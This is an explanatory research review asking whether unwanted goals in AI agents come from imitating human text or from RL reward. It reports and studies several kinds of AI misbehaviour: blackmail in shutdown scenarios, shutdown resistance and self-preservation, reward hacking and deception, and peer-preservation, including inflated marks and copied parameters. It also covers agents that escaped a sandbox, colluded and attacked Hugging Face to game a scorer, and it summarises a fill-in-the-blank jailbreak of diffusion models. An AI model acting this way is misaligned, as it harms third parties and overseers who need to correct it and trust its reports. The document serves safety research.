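The first is right for someone else's action and the second for the model's own. An action the model chooses in ignorance carries no information about the prize, so the model can learn about the prize only from what happens afterwards.

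Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A noisy expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model treats its own first play as the expert's. The probability it assigns to that machine being the best rises from 20% to 60%. If the machine then pays nothing, the probability falls only to 33%, which is still the highest of the five. The correct figure is 8%. In two of the paper's three sample runs, the model with this error settled on a wrong machine. With the correct update, the model was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

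A coding agent could make the same mistake if it wrote "The bug is in the date parser" before opening a file. People who write such a sentence have usually checked the code, so a good predictor of human text should then expect the parser to be faulty. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be negligible when the rest of the context is informative, for example if an error message names the faulty file, but serious when the context is ambiguous and the agent can't collect more data.

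Adding more recordings of experts doesn't solve this, because the experts' private knowledge shaped every recording. One solution is to let the model act and ask an expert what they would have done at each point. RL is another, because a policy that acts on false certainty finds fewer prizes. The distinction is therefore between learning from records and learning from one's own actions, and RL is only the most common way to learn from one's own actions. The paper's simulations don't include a language model trained with RL, so they don't show how much of the delusion RL removes in practice.

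Acting also complicates the argument for continuity. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof about $p^*$ with a whole trajectory in place of a single answer. But if a trajectory includes the environment's responses, the agent controls only part of it. In the box game, with a reward of 1 for the prize and 0 for the frog, reweighting the trajectories at $b = 0.1$ would put 99.995% of the probability on finding the prize, but no policy can do better than 50% without knowing where the prize is.

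In an uncertain environment, the soft Bellman equation has to average $V$ over the environment's possible replies. A model that only writes text doesn't need this average, because the next state is the current text plus the chosen token. When an agent runs a command, the reply is uncertain, so the agent's lookahead depends on how well it can predict that reply. LeCun wants a world model to supply this ability.

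### One attempt or two hundred

Researchers agree that RL raises the chance of success on a single attempt. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RL also lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They measured pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

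They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions on mathematics, and ran similar comparisons on code and on problems with pictures. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

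A made-up example shows how RL can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt but reduce the number of problems it solves over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

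Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, raised the whole curve. Adding a small KL penalty, which in theory should preserve variety, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

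Some of the newest work supports their view. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter model by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right after it. Given up to 64 attempts at each, the pre-RL model solved all 29. But when the researchers restarted a run that seemed to have levelled off and trained for another 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even when formatting errors weren't penalized, so not all of the gain came from better formatting.

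### More training, more attempts

These limits could arise because RL can only make an answer more likely after the model has produced it and received a reward. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that a new action has to succeed in a certain number of groups of attempts before the model learns it. The researchers could calculate this number before training, and it held across model sizes and several versions of the algorithm. If a model finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains it 0.16% of the time, and a group of 512 about 5%.

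Advocates of prolonged RL argue that earlier experiments stopped too soon. *Scaling Up RL* reports gains of 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles from long training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a related model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps and continued its training in two ways. Its mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 62.0 in 134 hours with 16 attempts per problem, and from 61.7 to 62.9 in 123 hours with 512. They conclude that some apparent limits of RL come from too little exploration.

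These results don't settle the dispute, because they are all single-attempt scores, which Yue's group expects to rise. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a more direct reply. It changes the training objective, and in most of its tests the trained model stayed ahead of the base model even at very large $k$. On a 2025 competition, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved every problem that the base model or a conventionally trained one solved, plus three more. The other two models also gave its solutions low probability. Three problems are not many, but the result suggests that the narrowing Yue's group found comes partly from the usual objective.

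### New combinations of old skills

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new ability. If a proof takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it completes the proof 0.24% of the time. If reinforcement learning (RL) raises each step to 90%, the model completes the proof 59% of the time, although it has learned no new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates new abilities in roughly this way, by making the model better at sub-tasks it can already do. The same arithmetic could help explain how agents came to finish week-long tasks.

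Experiments on combining skills have produced conflicting results. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved larger puzzles, and puzzles whose solutions had a structure they hadn't met in training. In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) may explain some of the conflict. A model that had seen some chains of two sub-problems before RL could solve chains of three to five after it. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each sub-problem.

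The best evidence that RL creates new abilities might come from tool use, where one search depends on the result of another. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on questions such as the nationality of a film's director, which takes one search to find the director and another to find the nationality. With one attempt per question, the base model solved 36% and the RL-trained model 34%. With 64 attempts, the RL-trained model solved 81 of 100 questions, the base model 77, and a model fine-tuned to imitate expert searches 73.

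Zhai and colleagues call this an expansion of ability, but the numbers only weakly support that. The RL-trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, while the base model solved one that the RL-trained model missed. If the two were equally able, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. A model with a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt would also fail all 64 attempts about half the time, so the five questions may not have been beyond the base model's ability. The RL-trained model's advantage over the one trained by imitation is clearer, at nine questions to one, and both had trained on the same 200 problems. *KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in search agents, where the trained model did better with two attempts than the base model with sixteen. But sixteen attempts is relatively few, since Yue's base models often needed many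 more to catch up.

Zhai and colleagues explain their result as reweighting but also call it a new ability, and they are right that the two descriptions are consistent. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that RL mostly sharpens what a model already does well and may add something new at the edge of what it can do. That fits most of these experiments, though many used models far smaller than today's leading agents. In their abilities, then, a base model and an agent seem to differ only in degree, but the difference can be large, because a skill that appears once in 200 attempts is of little use to someone who gets one attempt.

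### What training selects for

Even if RL only reweighted answers the base model could already give, it would still change why a given answer appears, and this is the clearest difference between a predictor and an agent. In the business-plan example, the base model gives flattering answers 10% of the time because people flatter about that often in such texts. The trained model gives them because raters liked them. If the raters came to prefer criticism, another round of training would make the trained model critical, even if people still wrote the same way.

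The algorithm doesn't determine whether a system is selected for matching the data or for winning approval. Jelassi and colleagues' energy-based fine-tuning uses an RL update but rewards a model for resembling real text, so it still selects for a match with the data. Filtering a base model's answers by raters' approval selects for approval without changing any parameters. Bengio's objection to reward therefore concerns what the reward measures, and it would also apply to the filter's output. LeCun's objection concerns whether the system can foresee the results of its actions, and changing what training selects for doesn't guarantee that it can.

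The two critiques overlap in the formula for $p^*$, which has one factor for each of Bengio's two sources of unwanted goals. The base probability $p_0$ comes from imitation, and $e^{r/b}$ comes from reward. Suppose the base model continues the story of the office computer due for replacement on Monday by copying its files elsewhere once in a thousand times. If copying them happens to raise the reward by 1, then at $b = 0.1$ the trained model copies them 96% of the time. If people had written so few such stories that the base probability was one in a billion, the same reward would raise it to only 0.002%.

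## Whether unwanted goals come from imitation or reward

Imitation and reward multiply in the formula for $p^*$, so it is hard to say which of the two caused a given behaviour. Suppose a base model responds to news of its replacement by copying its files elsewhere 1% of the time, and reward multiplies the odds of this by 20. The trained model then copies its files 17% of the time. If the developer removes enough stories about runaway computers to cut the base probability to 0.1%, the final figure falls to 2%. If the developer keeps the stories and drops the reward, it falls to 1%. A developer who ran only one of these experiments could blame nearly the whole problem on whichever factor it changed.

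Some comparisons are still informative. If a base model already shows the behaviour, reward isn't needed to produce it. If the behaviour becomes more common during RL, but not in a similar run with a different reward, the reward is at least amplifying it. And if two models differ only in their pretraining text, any difference in behaviour must come from imitation.

Base models are hard to test, however. Most can't use tools, and if the prompt reads like a story about a scheming computer, the most likely continuation is more scheming. Finished chatbots have a milder version of the same problem, since a model that treats a test as fiction may only be playing a role.

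### Different text, different choices

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that differed in its text about AI. The first model got ordinary web text. The second got the same text after a filter removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines and other non-human minds negatively, about 9% of the data. The third and fourth got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs facing high-stakes decisions behaved badly (third) or well (fourth).

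The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly substitute its own. The bad option always served an instrumental goal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the scenarios. The other third tested whether the effect would carry over to new situations.

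| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices, situations covered by the synthetic documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the first model had no strong leaning towards bad behaviour. But the rows differ widely, and imitation must have produced those differences, since none of these models had received any reward.

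It is less clear that stories about evil machines are the cause. The filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, favourable or not, so removing either kind could explain the second model's better score. Adding more bad examples made no difference in situations the documents didn't cover, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains enough of them to have the full effect. The good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to new situations.

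Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same further training: supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still made the bad choice 34% of the time, and the one pretrained on good examples did so 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the model pretrained on bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that later training may more easily suppress a behaviour the model has already seen often. If so, a developer can't predict how a finished model will behave just from the number of bad examples in its training data.

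The models weren't capable enough for long tasks with tools, and the researchers didn't use the method developers use to train agents, RL with automatically checked answers. A choice between two written options also measures the model's prediction of what an AI assistant would pick. An agent with a command line and three days to finish a job might act differently.

### Blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) examines a more dramatic failure in larger models. In one of the group's tests, an AI agent is instructed to serve American interests. It then reads in a company's emails that a man who is about to wipe it is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes responded to scenarios like this with blackmail. The paper considers three explanations for why Claude 4 did so. Its safety training might have accidentally encouraged the behaviour,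 or the behaviour might have spread from other training, such as training for new capabilities. The third possibility was that the safety training had a gap, because it consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Given tools and an inbox, the model might have fallen back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a thriller.

The researchers now think the third explanation is largely right. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name, as if its safety training applied mainly to a character called Claude. The researchers also trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. The stories didn't target blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large, well-made set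 of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI in a situation similar to the tests chose not to misbehave. The model's average rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the transcripts also included reasoning about ethics. Training on chats in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas reduced it to about 1%, with a tenth as much text. The model learned by imitation in every case, but the content of the examples mattered more than how closely they resembled the tests.

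But a treatment can work without showing what caused the problem. In the calculation at the start of this section, removing most of the stories cut the misbehaviour from 17% to 2%, although reward had multiplied its odds by 20. Kutasov and colleagues' evidence against reward comes from training several versions of a smaller model with RL. The benefit of the documents lasted, and behaviour improved even in the version that hadn't seen them. But all of that RL was meant to make the model harmless, so the experiment doesn't test the part of their second hypothesis about long training on code and mathematics. They also say that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to reward hack in an environment that encouraged it.

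The models' written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. In one typical example, a model argued that being decommissioned would end its ability to serve American interests, so it had to prevent this. Survival here is an instrumental goal, a means to another goal, which is consistent with Bengio's argument about reward. But a novelist would write the same reasoning for a machine facing shutdown, so the model could also be imitating fiction.

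### Learning to cheat

The best evidence that unwanted goals come from reward is from models that learn to cheat during RL. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI studied a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to exploit the tests in programming problems. Its tendency to deceive in situations involving tools rose as RL went on, while a baseline model's fell. RL by itself doesn't seem to cause deception, but rewarding cheating can.

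Imitation may still explain why one bad habit brought another with it. Suppose a pretrained model writes like a cheat 5% of the time and like an honest worker the rest of the time. The cheat exploits the tests on half of all problems and lies about 40% of them. The honest worker exploits the tests on 1% of problems and lies about 2%. Overall, the model lies about 4% of the time. Now suppose that reward favours only the attempts that exploit the tests. The cheat wrote 72% of those:

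$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.72.$$

A model that learned to write like the people who wrote those attempts would lie about 30% of the time, though nobody had rewarded a lie. These numbers are invented, but they show how reward could select a character while pretraining determines what else the character does. If so, there is no good answer to whether reward or pretraining caused the lying.

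The o3-mini experiment concerns deception, which is very different from resisting shutdown or seeking power, and it covers only one family of models. Tice and colleagues cite a later study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as showing that broad misalignment can also arise in realistic post-training. Tice and colleagues tried to protect their own models by pretraining them on good examples, but this didn't prevent broad misalignment after training on narrowly unsafe data. Good behaviour learned by imitation can apparently survive ordinary fine-tuning but still be lost when later training encourages bad behaviour.

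### Refusing to shut down

Self-preservation is the behaviour both theories predict most confidently. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when the instructions explicitly told them not to. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), researchers at Palisade, a group that studies such behaviour, have suggested that RL on mathematics and coding is partly responsible. This is plausible because a model rewarded only for finishing problems gets nothing for stopping when told to, so RL could teach it to treat a shutdown as another obstacle, like a missing software package.

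The results depend heavily on wording, though. Schlatter et al. found that models differed a great deal and that the strength and clarity of the instruction mattered. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, even though developers usually put their most important rules there. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that clearer instructions removed the resistance entirely in its own tests. It concludes that this kind of experiment provides little evidence that models have self-preservation as a terminal goal, one pursued for its own sake. The models were told to complete some tasks and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent this, and they may simply have prioritized the first instruction. Some of Gemini's reasoning also suggested that it thought the situation was a test.

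That is a good objection to the claim that models want to survive, but it is weaker against Bengio's argument about reward, which requires only an instrumental goal. An agent that blocks a shutdown to finish its work, but allows it after the work is done, would behave as that argument predicts. People who fear death still fear it after finishing their work, so a model that learned self-preservation from human writing should sometimes resist shutdown even when it has nothing left to do. An experimenter could distinguish imitation from reward better by comparing the same model before and after it finishes its tasks than by measuring again how often it resists.

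Imitation can produce the second kind of behaviour if someone sets out to teach it. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on short example answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving, then tested them in 36 new scenarios. In one, a user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, and the model kept recommending that the company leave it running during a migration, on the grounds that it had built up experience of the company's problems. A separate judge model scored this 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, though the trained model didn't refuse the work or deceive anyone. The experiment shows that self-interested talk learned from a few examples can spread to new situations without any reward. It doesn't show how much of this talk a model picks up from ordinary text, where it is mixed in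 with everything else.

Most shutdown tests are also far from ordinary use. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* points out that experimenters deliberately removed the acceptable alternatives, or announced an imminent shutdown, to provoke something rare. Such tests can show that a model is capable of resisting, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would.

### Protecting another model

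Bengio's favourite evidence for imitation is peer-preservation, in which one model protects another from being shut down. In the original study, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found it in all of them. In a typical task, one agent marked another's work, which was bad enough to fail, and a failing mark meant the second agent would be shut down. Some models raised the mark, while others changed the shutdown settings or copied the other model's parameters to a different server.

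Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompts didn't mention peer-preservation and that the models learned of their relationship with the other agent from documents they came across during the task. The models therefore weren't simply following an instruction to protect it. But the documents described how well the two agents had worked together, and a passage about a loyal colleague in danger strongly suggests how the story should continue.

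A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, used the same design and confirmed the main result on five models, though the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. Models again protected a peer more when the two had a good record of working together. The replication also examined when the behaviour appears during training, using published intermediate versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B. The rates of four kinds of misconduct added up to 16.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 17.5% after DPO and 15.1% in the finished model. Individual rates changed more than the total. Copying the peer's parameters fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%.

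This is weak evidence for imitation. The behaviour was present before preference training and didn't increase with it, but the base model couldn't use tools, so nobody knows whether the behaviour came from pretraining or fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is also imitation, but its examples often come from other models, which may have been trained with RL. We can also infer little from a small open model about what happens when a company trains a much larger one on long agentic tasks.

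When the replication replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who would lose their job, the four models tested protected the person about as strongly as they had protected the AI. These models showed no sign of the loyalty to one's own kind that Bengio had suggested. They might have learned general kindness to colleagues from human writing, or equally from raters, who presumably prefer considerate answers. Some Claude models refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical, which looks more like moral training applied too broadly than a drive to protect one's own kind. Peer-preservation is therefore weak evidence against reward as the source of unwanted goals. Rewards for solving problems may not easily explain it, but companies also reward models for being nice.

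### Why agents broke into Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in happened during a cybersecurity evaluation of agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Nobody had designed the break-in as a test of self-interested behaviour. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning.

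Each agent was supposed to break into a practice target using one particular flaw. The designers of the exercise estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40% of the targets. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They expected an automatic scorer to check whether they had used the permitted flaw, and they aimed to learn from Hugging Face how the scorer worked.

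METR used an AI system to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack, allowing more than one reason per agent. Of these agents, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 cited helping peers. About 60% seemed mainly interested in the scorer. METR had no time to check the classifications carefully, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

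The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task. One did so and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One declined to take part because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher to ask for access to data. But across all the transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

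This fits the argument about reward quite well. The agents pursued a score past the point where their instructions told them to stop, even though this was an evaluation and a higher score presumably brought them nothing. OpenAI itself called the main model involved, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, highly persistent, which is a trait that training on hard problems rewards.

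Imitation may explain some of the rest. The agents divided the work into teams with owners, deadlines and vetoes, and they wrote about helping "the collective". Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results might help others. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do that, but one imitating human stories might, since many are about people sacrificing themselves for a group. However, several of these agents had already concluded that they couldn't pass, so they had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations. If so, reward may have directly taught them to cooperate, and it would be a mistake to count their loyalty as evidence of imitation.

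### Leaky sandboxes or learned goals

LeCun blames such incidents on leaky sandboxes. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

LeCun is right about the sandboxes. Agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and with proper isolation they could not have reached Hugging Face. His claim about what OpenAI asked for is harder to defend. OpenAI instructed the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned them that other methods would fail. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had authorised an attack on the practice target but not on Hugging Face. LeCun's description is accurate only if "asked" refers to the score the agents were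 trying to get, which would make it close to Bengio's account of reward hacking.

In his September essay, Bengio traces the year's incidents to both RL and imitation, though he offers these explanations as hypotheses. They are compatible with LeCun's point about security. The break-in at Hugging Face would have required both a learned goal that led the agents to try it and a leaky sandbox that let them out. The two men differ over which to fix. If LeCun is right, better engineering would be enough, but Bengio expects more capable agents with the same goals to find leaks that the engineers missed.

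The incident doesn't fit LeCun's theory of why agents are dangerous very neatly. He says that agents can't predict the consequences of their actions, but many of these agents correctly noted that they were going beyond their task, and continued. They did make one large error of prediction. OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to get round, and the agents had already worked out answers that would have earned them full marks. With a better model of the scorer, they would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face, but they would still have had the same goal and would have passed by cheating with those answers.

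Researchers could test LeCun's reading by giving similar agents impossible tasks in a secure environment and explicitly banning them from touching anything outside it. If the agents reported that the task was impossible and stopped, the problem would lie mostly in how OpenAI had set up the evaluation, much as clearer instructions ended the resistance in some shutdown tests. If they kept looking for ways out, security would be containing the behaviour without removing its cause. The agents' remarks about scope make the second result more likely, but an explicit ban might still work where a general sense of being out of scope did not.

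Determining whether an unwanted goal came from imitation or reward requires access to the training process. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained the main model. OpenAI has said agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, two months before the attack. If those agents scored higher as a result, RL would have reinforced the habit, and the training records should show it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to let outside researchers search training data for similar episodes. It also describes ablation tests, in which a developer removes part of the data and checks whether the behaviour changes.

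For this incident, a developer could repeat the RL without the episodes in which cheating was rewarded, or without the training to collaborate. It could also keep the RL the same but start from a model first trained on Kutasov and colleagues' stories. Because the two factors multiply, a good experiment would include all four combinations of the original and altered text with the original and altered reward. Suppose that altering the text alone halved the odds of cheating, altering the reward alone cut them to a tenth, and altering both cut them to a twentieth. The two sources would then be acting separately, and reward would have a much stronger effect than text. If altering both had a much larger or smaller effect than that, the reward would be changing how the model uses the characters it learned from text, as in the example of the cheat and the honest worker.

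Nobody outside OpenAI can run this experiment on the model that did most of the damage, and OpenAI's own researchers currently can't either. The company deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and told METR it was no longer available for research.

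## Whether the same goals would arise without next-token prediction

Researchers can study systems built without next-token prediction, though they can't retrain OpenAI's encrypted model without it. Diffusion language models learn from human text but don't generate it one token at a time. Game-playing agents learn from reward without reading any text. LeCun's design plans its actions, uses very little RL and has no text predictor at its centre. Bengio and colleagues expect self-preservation from almost any system that optimises for an outcome, but they attribute drives copied from humans to training on text.

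### Text in any order

The smallest change is to keep the text and drop the token-by-token order. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks. At each step the network guesses all of them, keeps the guesses with the highest probability, and tries the others again. In training, software hides a random share $m$ of the tokens in a real text, and the network learns to restore them. The loss is the average, over many choices of which tokens to hide, of

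$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid \text{visible tokens}).$$

Several diffusion language models appeared in 2025. LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, performed about as well as an autoregressive model of similar size. Inception Labs sold a fast coding model called Mercury, and Google demonstrated Gemini Diffusion. Ant Group later built a 100-billion-parameter version of LLaDA by converting an existing autoregressive model.

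LeCun's compounding-error formula assumes a separate, final decision for every token. A diffusion model might fill 1,000 blanks in 100 steps, and some versions can revise earlier choices, so the formula doesn't apply as stated. But these models can make a different kind of error when they fill several blanks at once. Suppose two blanks should hold the name of a city, and New York and San Francisco are equally likely. A model that fills both blanks in the same step chooses each word independently, so half the time it writes "New Francisco" or "San York".

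A diffusion language model imitates the same thing as a next-token model, because both losses are lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the training texts. If one in a thousand training stories about an office computer facing replacement ends with the computer copying its files elsewhere, an ideal model of either kind gives such stories that ending one time in a thousand.

Reward then works in the same way, because the formula for the best policy, $p^*$, uses the probabilities of whole answers, regardless of the order in which the model writes their words. Developers do train these models on reward. In the 2025 project d1, for example, researchers used RL to train LLaDA on mathematics problems whose answers a computer could check.

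Real networks fall short of the ideal, so two models could learn different habits from the same text. Safety tests could reveal this, but DIJA, a well-known jailbreak from 2025, tests for misuse rather than goals. The attacker supplies harmful instructions with blanks in them, and the model fills in the blanks to fit the surrounding words, even if it would refuse the same request asked as a question. A test of goals would run the blackmail and shutdown scenarios on a diffusion model and an autoregressive model trained on the same text and with the same rewards. If Bengio is right, the two should misbehave at similar rates.

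### Reward without text

Training with rewards produced unwanted goals before ChatGPT existed. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher than human players on average. The researchers wanted it to race, but they had rewarded it for points. The agent in the coin game described earlier failed differently, because it learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct.

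An even earlier program is closer to what LeCun proposes. In 2013 the computer scientist Tom Murphy wrote software that recorded a person playing a Nintendo game and looked for numbers in the console's memory that tended to go up. It then played by trying button presses in an emulator, a program that copies the console exactly, and choosing those that made the numbers rise. It was bad at Tetris, and just before the last piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed.

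Murphy's program had a perfect world model, because the emulator predicted the result of every button press without error. Accurate prediction let it find the pause button. Nobody had told it to avoid losing, and it had not been trained on stories about machines that fear their own end.

This hardly counts as self-preservation, because the program searched only a short way ahead in a game with no off switch and no people. These cases show that reward or planning can produce behaviour the designers didn't want, but they don't show that such a system would resist its operators.

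### How LeCun's planner chooses an action

LeCun would replace the trained policy with a planner. His 2022 position paper combines the world model with a perception module and a cost module. The perception module estimates the current state of the world, and the cost module scores predicted states, where lower is better. An actor proposes sequences of actions, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the design because he doesn't specify how it should break a task into subgoals.

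The cost has two parts. The intrinsic cost, $\mathrm{IC}$, is fixed by the designers and measures immediate discomfort, such as a low battery. The critic, $\mathrm{TC}$, is a network that learns from stored experience to predict later intrinsic costs, so that the planner doesn't have to simulate the whole future. For a state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$,

$$s_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(s_t, a_t), \qquad C(s) = \mathrm{IC}(s) + \mathrm{TC}(s), \qquad F = \sum_t C(s_t).$$

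The actor starts with a rough plan, and the world model predicts the states that plan would produce. The actor then calculates how a small change to each action would affect the total cost $F$, adjusts the plan to lower it, and repeats. When $F$ stops falling, the system carries out the first action or two, observes the world again and makes a new plan.

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup across a room. The direct route takes 3 seconds but has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase, and a detour takes 8 seconds. If the penalty is 1 for each second and 100 for a broken vase, the direct route has an expected penalty of 3 + 10 = 13 and the detour has a penalty of 8, so the robot takes the detour. If the designers forgot to include a penalty for breaking the vase, the direct route's penalty is only 3, and the robot takes it however accurately its world model predicts the risk to the vase.

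Because planning this way is slow, LeCun suggests training a fast policy to imitate the planner's choices, much as a person practises a skill until it needs no thought. The fast policy runs without the world model or the cost module, so if it copies the planner badly in some rare situation, nothing in that mode would catch the mistake.

### Training a JEPA

The world model in this design is a JEPA. Its training uses pairs of related inputs, $x$ and $y$, such as the video before and after a certain moment. Two encoder networks turn them into lists of numbers, $s_x$ and $s_y$, and a predictor estimates the second list from the first. The error to minimise is

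$$E = D(s_y, \mathrm{Pred}(s_x, z)),$$

where $D$ measures distance and $z$ stands for whatever $x$ leaves open. If the video shows a car approaching a fork in the road, $z$ could be 0 for left and 1 for right. The leaves on the trees by the road needn't appear in $s_y$ at all.

The two encoders can easily get the error down to zero without learning anything by giving the same output for every input, which researchers call collapse. One method LeCun recommends, VICReg, adds a penalty when any number in the lists varies too little from one example to the next, and another when two numbers rise and fall together. Designers must also limit how much information $z$ can hold, or $z$ could contain the answer.

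This training teaches the model what tends to follow what, and does not reward results. The goals come in only through the cost module.

### What the planners can do so far

Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports $1.03 billion in funding for AMI Labs, but the company has shown little in public. Its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, told a conference in September that it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Much of the public evidence comes from elsewhere, including Meta.

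Meta's V-JEPA 2 trained on over a million hours of internet video and then on just 62 hours of robot recordings. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, reports that it could control a robot arm it had no data from. The model took about 16 seconds to plan each action, so a task of 100 actions would take nearly half an hour. A comparable planner that predicted pixels needed about four minutes per action.

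Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained larger versions, with up to 8 billion parameters, on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. A user gives the system a photograph of the result they want. The planner then looks for the sequence of $H$ actions whose predicted end state is closest to the photograph:

$$\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}} \lVert \hat{z}_{t+H} - z_g \rVert_1,$$

where $\hat{z}_{t+H}$ is the representation the model predicts after $H$ steps and $z_g$ is the representation of the photograph. On a real arm, success at grasping, lifting and moving objects rose with the size of the model. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were holding. To keep errors from building up as the model plans ahead, the researchers trained it partly on its own predictions, much as others have done with language models.

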